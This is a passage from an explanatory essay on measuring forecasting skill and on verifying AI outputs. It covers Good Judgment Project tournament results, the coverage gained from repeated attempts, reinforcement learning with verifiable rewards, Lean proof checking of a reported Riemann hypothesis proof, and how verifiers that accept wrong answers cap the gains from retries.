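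How long 785 questions take depends on how quickly they resolve and how many are open at once:

| Each question resolves in | One at a time | 50 at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 15 years | 16 weeks | 1 week |
| A year | 785 years | 16 years | 1 year |
| A decade | 7,850 years | 160 years | 10 years |

The last column is too optimistic because it assumes the questions are independent. One war or recession can settle dozens of forecasts in the same direction. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.01, then 785 questions carry about as much information as 89 independent ones. The problem is worst for forecasts decades ahead, because the only practical way to get a large sample is to ask many questions at once.

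Many contests are too short to rank their entrants reliably. *Who has the best probabilities?* calculates that if two forecasters' predictions typically differ by 0.1, their scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. The paper's author once won a tournament by 0.002. In simulations reported in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), lucky, unskilled entrants finished ahead of honest, highly skilled ones.

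### The Good Judgment Project

The US intelligence agencies made the largest attempt to collect enough questions. After a National Academy of Sciences report stressed the need to track the accuracy of analysts' forecasts, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year.

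In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. The first two years had 199 questions, which stayed open for about three and a half months on average. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

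At the end of the first year the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of twelve experimental groups. They put these 60 "superforecasters", whom they describe as the top 2%, into five elite teams. The table below gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that were open for at least a month. (The project used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so these are half the published figures.)

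| | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters were slightly more accurate in a question's first week than untrained individuals were in its last. People chose which questions to answer, so these raw averages aren't perfectly comparable, but the superforecasters also did much better when the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty.

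Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. A season of that length can identify someone with an edge of 0.04, but it gives little evidence of who is best among people who differ by 0.01.

### Did the edge last?

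Anyone who ranks thousands of people will find some at the top, even if they all guessed, so it takes a second year of forecasts to test for skill. If the first year's winners had merely been lucky, they should have fallen back to the average in the second, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*.

The 2014 paper found "no evidence" of this, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports some regression, using figures from Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected from luck alone. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. At that correlation, someone who is two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 better the next.

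The superforecasters as a group did not fall back in the second year, probably because they had moved into elite teams. Teamwork may have helped their results about as much as fading luck hurt them. The researchers kept no comparison group of top forecasters working alone, so it is hard to say how much of the second-year performance came from skill they already had in the first.

A cleaner test leaves out the elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people who had made at least 30 predictions over the two years. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. People had attempted about 15 of those questions on average. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart.

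Fifteen questions are far too few to show that one person is skilled. They were enough here because the comparison was between groups of 100, in which individual luck mostly cancels out. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on the others. Some people can clearly forecast political events a few months ahead, though Kahneman and Klein's judgement that long-term political forecasting is impossible may still hold for forecasts many years ahead.

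The project's best-known result concerns a different question. Mellers and colleagues write that its methods let intelligent lay people forecast 30% more accurately than professional intelligence analysts, even those with classified information. As *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* explains, the project's entry in that comparison was a combined forecast. It gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result closer to 0 or 1. The figure is therefore evidence for a way of combining forecasts, and doesn't show that a typical superforecaster would beat a typical analyst. (Researchers now also use superforecasters as a yardstick for AI systems, though Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports complaints that the comparison favours the machines.)

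Some researchers are looking for signs of skill that they can measure without waiting for a season of outcomes. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) develops short tests using data from 170 people, each of whom also forecast 15 questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead rates forecasters' written reasons and combines 60 ratings into one measure of quality. Both approaches could save a lot of time, but researchers still have to check them against forecasts with known outcomes.

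### Training, teams and updating

The project assigned people to training and teams at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of cause and effect. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Kokotajlo reports that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four years. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, apparently because their members shared news and argued about each other's reasoning.

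In their 2015 analysis, Mellers and colleagues found that frequent updating correlated more strongly with accuracy than anything else they measured. Its correlation with the Brier score was −0.49, compared with −0.30 for being in a team and −0.17 for training (negative because lower scores are better). Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

However, people chose how often to update, and those who returned to a question later had more news to go on. When the researchers looked only at people's first forecasts, the association between updating and accuracy disappeared, while those for training, teams and intelligence remained. Updating seems to help mainly by keeping forecasts current. Forecasts of 100% made soon after a question opened were right only about 70% of the time, which the researchers attribute to people who never revised them.

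### What did feedback contribute?

Whenever a question closed, the project recalculated the volunteers' Brier scores, and leaderboards displayed the best scores in each group. Mellers and colleagues argue that this feedback let people learn by doing. They compare the volunteers with meteorologists, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who get clear results repeatedly and are well calibrated.

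But every group got this feedback, so the tournament can't show what would have happened without it. Ability, effort and selection also explain much of the result. People were more accurate if they were more intelligent, knew more about politics or spent longer on each question. Mellers and her colleagues conclude in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

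In the 2015 analysis, the number of questions people attempted had almost no correlation with their accuracy. If feedback were the main cause of accuracy, people who answered more questions should have become more accurate. The project's researchers later compared returning forecasters with newcomers and found that a previous year's experience made no significant difference. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists fifteen things associated with good forecasting, roughly in order of importance and confidence, with past performance first and practice last.

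Some evidence points the other way. Scores on an abstract reasoning test correlated with Brier scores at −0.22 on the first 50 questions but only −0.10 on the last 50. The weaker correlation is consistent with practice gradually making up for differences in ability, but the later questions may just have depended less on reasoning.

The superforecasters were better calibrated than other people, but the 2014 paper attributes their accuracy in large part to resolution, which feedback teaches less well than calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants became better calibrated after one session of feedback. Carl can learn from his Brier score to stop saying 90%, but to work out which government is about to fall, he has to read the news and think about it, which the superforecasters did a great deal.

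Feedback helped most clearly in identifying skilled forecasters. Without scores, the researchers could not have picked those 60 people out of more than two thousand.

### Questions that can be scored

A forecaster can prove skill only if everyone can agree on what was predicted and whether it happened. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy apparently took this to mean better odds, and the invasion failed. Mellers and colleagues also cite research in which people put numbers on such phrases. For "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

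A forecaster who says only "likely" can also choose her number after the event. If it happens, she can say she meant 90%, for a penalty of 0.01. If it doesn't, she can say she meant 55%, for a penalty of 0.30. When the true chance is 70%, her average penalty will be about 0.10. An honest forecaster who knows the true chance and states it beforehand will average 0.21, which is the best that skill can achieve.

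Stating a forecast as a numerical probability solves part of the problem, and precision helps. When researchers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to a seven-step scale like the one US intelligence analysts use, the forecasters' average Brier scores got 6 to 10% worse, depending on the spacing of the steps.

The event needs to be defined just as clearly. One tournament question asked whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, and defined "significant" as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Another asked whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's government debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011, which could be settled by checking the agency's published decisions. When a question had several possible answers, they had to cover every outcome, so the question about Taiwan's presidential election offered the two main candidates and "neither".

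Even when questions are well worded, forecasters can pick only the ones that suit them. In the tournament, IARPA wrote the questions, and a superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the agency chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Questions with obvious answers hardly distinguish one forecaster from another. In the scores shown to volunteers, anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the others in their group, so skipping hard questions gave them no advantage over an average forecaster who answered.

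## What do repeated attempts gain when answers can be checked?

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could not forecast the clash at sea again after learning that it had happened, but someone looking for a proof, or for a program that passes its tests, can fail repeatedly and submit the one attempt that worked. The benefit of these repeated attempts can partly be calculated.

### Coverage

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt is right, and assume for now that every attempt has the same chance, whatever happened to the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The probability that at least one is right, which AI researchers call *coverage*, is therefore

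1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance, coverage grows like this:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 69 | 100 | 299 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1% | 9.6% | 50% | 63% | 95% | 99.3% |

A hundred attempts with a 1% chance each don't guarantee a success, because some batches of a hundred contain two or three successes and others contain none. Later attempts also add less to the chance of at least one success. The first adds one percentage point, and the 500th adds less than a hundredth of a point. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about three million attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. No person could make that many, but a company with enough computers might.

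Coverage measures only whether at least one attempt is right. If a source is right 1% of the time, 500 attempts will include a right answer more than 99% of the time, and a perfect verifier can pick it out. Without a verifier, someone who picked one of the 500 at random would be right 1% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula is too optimistic for most real problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, applied it to published attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model from Meta. The model's average success rate was 27%. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have given coverage of 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%, but the model's measured success rates on the individual problems gave 61%.

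The average hid how uneven the problems were. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128, so ten tries at those gained next to nothing, while on the easiest ones most of the ten tries were unnecessary. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose that the model has a 54% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, which gives the same average of 27%:

| Attempts per problem | Coverage if all problems are equally hard | Coverage if half are impossible |
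|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 49% |
| 10 | 96% | 50% |

Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is one of the impossible ones. The chance of success is 27% on the first attempt, but about 1% on the sixth if the first five have failed. In this sense the attempts are correlated, even though the model starts afresh every time.

Real problems are seldom impossible. With thousands of attempts per problem, Llama's coverage reached 98%, so it must have solved nearly all of the 44 at least once. But problems with a low chance of success can take many attempts to solve. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the share still unsolved after *N* attempts is 1/(*N* + 1), or one in 11 after ten attempts. If every problem had a 50% chance, the share after ten attempts would be one in 1,024. A right answer that turns up once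 in a thousand attempts is also useless if nobody recognises it. Choosing Llama's most frequent answer solved only about 43% of the problems.

Adding a second model helps less than it would if the models' failures were unrelated, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing attempts from Llama and Gemma-7B, a Google model, gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been unrelated. Both models are old, and current ones solve far more of these problems on the first try, so the percentages are out of date. But larger systems also fail on some of the same problems. Iyengar also looked at 175 AI systems that developers had entered in a test of 500 real software issues, and found 26 issues that none of the systems had resolved.

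### Retries in training

Llama was the same model on its last attempt as on its first. Developers can also use the results of attempts to change the model, through a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A common version works like this:

1. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition problems with an answer key or coding tasks with tests.
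2. The model writes several attempts at one problem, say eight.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the batch. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the positive attempts more likely and the negative ones less likely.
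5. The model moves on to another problem, and the cycle repeats a great many times.

The model receives only a 1 or a 0 for each attempt, with no explanation of its mistakes. If all eight attempts in a batch fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a batch of eight contains a success 8% of the time, and a batch of 64 contains one 47% of the time. So on hard problems, the model may need many attempts to get any useful feedback.

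The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* treats this kind of training as a search. AlphaEvolve, the guess-and-check system, searches for a solution to one problem, while reinforcement learning searches for a *policy*, or way of answering, that gets the training problems right. Both searches need a verifier, but the one used in training relies on an answer key. A new competition problem comes without one, and checking the trained model's answer may be almost as hard as solving the problem. Much like the weather forecaster, the model then gives an unchecked answer after a lot of scored practice.

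### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's "verifier's law" generalises from this. Besides linking ease of training to ease of checking, it makes a much stronger claim, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The housing claim about 2045 fails most of his five conditions:

| Condition | Competition problem with an answer key | "The housing policy will succeed by 2045" |
|---|---|---|
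| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Only if someone first defines "succeed" |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | It takes nineteen years |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | Yes, but not before 2045 |
| The check tracks quality with little noise | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach the right number | Poorly, because rents depend on much besides the policy |
| The check can rank answers as better or worse | No, only right or wrong | Partly, if the claim includes a probability |

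Wei believes the law mainly because neural networks learn through very many small adjustments. When checks are quick and reliable, developers can make many adjustments, each carrying a lot of information. He also points out that some work beforehand can make a task more verifiable. Reading code to check that it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written a good set of tests, checking any number of programs is quick. Forecasting tournaments do something similar when they define exactly what counts as an outbreak of bird flu.

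His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But he also notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would be unlikely to become popular. The evidence therefore has the same gap as the employer's records of the people she hired. Few people have tried to measure how well AI does at tasks that are hard to check, and good performance on them would be hard to show.

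In his law, Wei calls the ease of training "proportional" to how verifiable a task is, but he gives no unit for either. The stronger claim is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve." Whenever AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can answer that the task is impossible or hasn't been solved yet.

Encryption shows why an easy check may not be enough. Anyone can instantly test whether a 128-bit key unlocks a file, but a computer that tried a billion keys a second would need more than a thousand billion billion years to find the right one by guessing. Trying a wrong key doesn't reveal how close it was. In the hexagon problem, a slightly tighter packing gets a slightly better score, so a search can build on it. Wei's fifth condition, the ability to rank answers, may therefore matter a great deal when *p* is tiny. He says most benchmarks don't meet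 it, although averaging over many problems can partly make up for that.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. People used to translate ordinary proofs into this form by hand, which took about 20 years of human work for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres in three dimensions. AI systems now do the translating. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days.

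Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians for writing and checking such proofs. It treats a statement as a *type* and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has that type. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a one-line example, a proof that if *a* = *b*, then *b* = *a*. Lean displays what the user may assume (*a* = *b*) and what remains to prove (*b* = *a*). The user enters a short command, called a *tactic*, which here means "use the assumption with its sides swapped". Lean expands the tactic into a complete proof object, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that this object is a proof of *b* = *a*.

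Proofs with millions of lines go through the same kernel. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof objects. The much larger set of tools that help people and AI systems write proofs can contain bugs without making Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Because Lean can respond to each tactic, an AI system can retry single steps as well as whole proofs. If a system gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is about one in a million. If it could check each step and retry it if it was wrong, it would need about 40 single-step attempts on average. Real proof searches are harder because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads to a proof, so a system can take many valid steps and still reach a dead end. *Aristotle* (2025) describes an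 AI theorem prover that uses Lean's feedback to search for proofs step by step, then puts the finished proof into one file and runs it through Lean again.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than a conventional paper, and others accepted the result long before anyone could have read all of it.

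That time was one day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. The communities wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Lean's kernel and several other checkers then accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

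The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, found no errors in the about 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on. Five days after the original release, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed, under six different kernels.

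Using so many checkers mattered because a checker can itself have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026, and that people briefly found a number of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Breitner had just written a checker that was formally proven unable to accept a false theorem, and the communities used it on Alpöge's proof.

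Because the Riemann proof could be checked, nobody needed to know how many failed attempts came before it, whereas an investor judging a successful mutual fund needs to know about the failed ones. It also didn't matter that Alpöge worked for the company whose AI he was using, or that Claude had no record of solving problems this important. The number of failed attempts would matter if the check accepted even a few wrong answers.

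In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's work. It still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved a weaker result that raised the share of zeros known to lie where Riemann expected from 41.6% to 67.2%. When similar attempts keep failing, trying a different kind of attempt can be more useful than repeating the same kind.

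Human referees are much slower than automated checkers. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. The checkers provided certainty in a day that the theorem is true, but not much understanding of why. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

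Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In the real theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a statement, though nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake could make a hard theorem trivial, and then the proof would pass. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and of the 290 or so theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because its statement was already in Mathlib.

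The result fits verifier's law well, since AI succeeded at a task with an excellent verifier sooner than many mathematicians had expected. It doesn't show that AI will do as well elsewhere. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that models able to solve the hardest problems in those fields may still struggle to plan a wedding.

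### Is it the attempts or the feedback?

An AI system working in Lean gets extra attempts and error messages together, so we can't tell from its successes which of the two helps. Necula (2026) separated them in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* The model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. One type of question asked for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. The model answered every question three times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs in total. An answer counted as exact only if the program ran, selected the right data, and gave the right numbers in the right form and unit.

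| What the model received | Attempts | Programs that ran | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1 | 78.9% | 27.8% |
| The question and a description of the dataset | 1 | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| The same, plus error messages after a failure | Up to 3 | 100% | 76.7% |
| The same description, but no error messages | Up to 3 | 96.7% | 76.7% |

In the last condition, whenever a program failed, the system sent the original request again without including the failed program or any indication that it had failed. The model still got 69 of 90 answers exactly right, the same number as when it was given the error messages. Retries also turned failed programs into exact answers about as often without error messages (10 of 15) as with them (14 of 20).

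The kind of failure may explain this. When the model had the dataset description but only one attempt, 21 of its 90 programs failed, and 15 of those broke a safety rule by importing a forbidden module. A model that makes this mistake on some attempts will often avoid it on the next. If 76.7% of programs run on the first try and failures are independent, 98.7% should run within three tries, which is close to the 96.7% that did. Error messages would probably help more with a mistake that the model makes every time.

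The jump from 51.1% to 76.7% overstates what the retries achieved. Retries added 14 exact answers (16 percentage points) with error messages and 10 (11 points) without them. The rest of the 26-point gain came from better first attempts, which seems to have been luck, since they used the same prompt as the single-attempt condition.

Information given in advance helped at least as much as the retries. The dataset description raised the share of exact answers by 23 percentage points without extra attempts, and the number of runs that failed because they selected the wrong data fell from 39 to 4.

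Even in the condition without error messages, the system needed a verifier, because it had to detect a failure before it could ask the model to try again. The verifier checked only that a program obeyed the safety rules, ran, and printed its output in the required format, so a program that did all this but printed the wrong number passed. With three attempts allowed, 23% of the programs that ran gave wrong answers that the system didn't detect when the model saw error messages, and 21% did when it didn't see them. Many of these answers had the wrong unit or the wrong form. More attempts would not have corrected them, since the system stopped at the first program that passed.

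An earlier run of the experiment had a fault in the opposite direction. The instructions left out two formatting details that the scoring program required, so the program marked correct answers as wrong. With error messages and up to three attempts, the model scored 53.3%. Once the instructions included the details, it scored 76.7%.

Necula's finding about error messages comes from one model and 30 tasks. The messages could have helped or harmed by about 12 percentage points without the experiment detecting it. They were also deliberately limited to forbidden code, crashes and badly formatted output, and never indicated whether an answer was right. Weather forecasters wouldn't improve much either if they learned only whether their forecasts were properly formatted.

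## What happens when the check itself makes mistakes?

More than a fifth of the programs that passed the automatic check in Necula's experiment gave wrong answers. That figure depends on both how often the model made mistakes and how often the check missed them. A verifier's *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, measures only the misses. Lean's rate is very close to zero, but the rates of software tests and AI judges often aren't. In those cases, extra attempts can stop helping long before the retry budget runs out.

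### The precision ceiling

Suppose an AI system makes up to *N* attempts at a problem and submits the first one the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects them all, the system submits nothing. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and *f* the false acceptance rate.

The chance that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it is *a* = τ*p*. The chance that an attempt is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway is *f*(1 − *p*). The verifier therefore accepts any given attempt with probability

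*s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

For the system to hand in a right answer on attempt *k*, the verifier must reject the first *k* − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹, and attempt *k* must then be right and pass, which has probability *a*. Adding this up over all *N* attempts gives the chance of handing in a right answer:

*a* + *a*(1 − *s*) + … + *a*(1 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹ = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

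Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that collects every accepted answer and picks one at random. The right-hand bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. But *a*/*s*, the chance that an accepted answer is right, doesn't depend on *N*. It is the *precision ceiling*, and no number of attempts can raise the result above it.

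Take a problem with *p* = 0.01 and a verifier that accepts every right answer (τ = 1) and 5% of wrong ones:

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt is right (coverage) | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| The system hands in a right answer | 1% | 7.7% | 16.8% | 16.8% |

With ten attempts, the verifier does almost as well as a perfect one. After a hundred, more attempts don't help. If the system made all 500 attempts and checked each one, about 5 right answers and 25 wrong ones would pass, and it would have no way to tell them apart.

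The ceiling depends heavily on how hard the problem is. These are its values when τ = 1:

| Chance that one attempt is right | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers seems very reliable on problems that the system solves half the time. On problems that it solves once in a hundred attempts, five out of six accepted answers are wrong. People are most tempted to use retries on hard problems, because single attempts rarely succeed, but accepted answers to those problems deserve the least trust. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease, most of the positive results come from healthy people.

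Writing the ceiling as odds shows how good a verifier has to be. Among accepted answers, the odds of right to wrong are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × τ/*f*.

An accepted answer is 95% likely to be right when the odds in its favor are 19 to 1. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right (*p* = 0.01), τ/*f* must be about 1,900 to reach those odds, so a verifier that accepts every right answer can accept only one wrong answer in 1,900. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, the verifier can accept only one wrong answer in 19 million. An attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis is very unlikely to succeed, which is a good reason to run a claimed proof through several checkers.

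False rejections do less damage. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting half of the right ones only roughly doubles the number of attempts the system needs. But if it accepts some wrong answers, halving τ lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling *f*.

### Why more attempts can do harm

The argument comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). At the time, many researchers hoped that cheap models could match expensive ones by trying again until an answer passed a check. Stroebl and his colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the few tests that come with each exercise as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests that other researchers wrote later for the same exercises as the ground truth.

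One exercise is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the solution passed.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For many weak models, that share was so large that even unlimited attempts would have left them less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. The effect came mostly from exercises with poor tests.

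Stroebl and colleagues also worked out how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They sorted the HumanEval exercises into easy ones (58%), which the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved 87% of the time, and hard ones (42%), which it solved 13% of the time. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table follows from those figures, and each row assumes that the tests have rejected all earlier attempts.

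| Attempt | Chance that the exercise is an easy one | This attempt is right and passes | This attempt is wrong and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

The model solves most easy exercises at once, so by the third attempt it is almost certainly working on a hard one. A program that passes the check at that point is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computing costs nothing. If a bug does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't try at all. When the researchers replayed real attempts, counting a bug as four times as harmful as a correct program was useful, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

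Those models are now old, and the exercises are easy for current ones. The formula doesn't depend on the models or the exercises, but the false acceptance rate depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar measured this rate for 17 models on HumanEval, using the same tests, and it rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

A weak model's passing programs can be wrong more often than a strong model's even when the tests catch a larger share of the weak model's mistakes. Those mistakes are presumably often so crude that any test catches them, while a strong model's are subtler. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. Its ceiling, the share of its passing programs that are right, is then 88%. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, its ceiling is 97%. The strong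 model's passing programs are more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

A false acceptance rate measured on last year's model may therefore not hold for this year's. If the verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail, resetting the passing score for each answering model can fix this. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 scoring models let through more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. After he reset the passing scores so that 90% of each answering model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce.

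### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many tasks have no tests to run. Developers then often let the attempts vote, or ask other AI models to judge them.

Voting treats the most common answer as correct, and Llama's results on competition problems showed how far it can fall short of coverage. More votes don't close that gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over a thousand attempts will almost certainly pick the wrong answer, which makes it less reliable than a single attempt.

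AI judges can also share mistakes. Iyengar used public records of eight AI judges assessing answers by Llama-3.1-70B, another 2024 model, to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

It might still seem safer to ask several judges and follow the majority. Since the precision ceiling depends on τ/*f*, this raises the ceiling only if it improves that ratio, and Iyengar compared the two rates for one judgement and for a majority of nine:

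| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 93.1% | 50.7% |
| Majority of nine | 95.5% | 53.4% |

The majority accepted 2.6% more of the right answers and 5.2% more of the wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong answers accepted got slightly worse. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although its average hardly moved. The share of right answers handed in changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The extra judging was mostly a waste of money, but it helped on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones there, and with 64 attempts per question it added 4.8 points.

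Iyengar constructs an example to show how a majority vote can lower the ceiling. Suppose that 40% of answers are right and that every judge accepts the same 90% of them. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough to convince a judge 75% of the time, and the rest convince a judge 5% of the time. A single judgement accepts 47% of wrong answers, so the ceiling is 56%. The majority of a very large panel accepts all of the plausible ones, or 60% of wrong answers, and the ceiling falls to 50%.

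Researchers summarise this kind of overlap as an effective number of votes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

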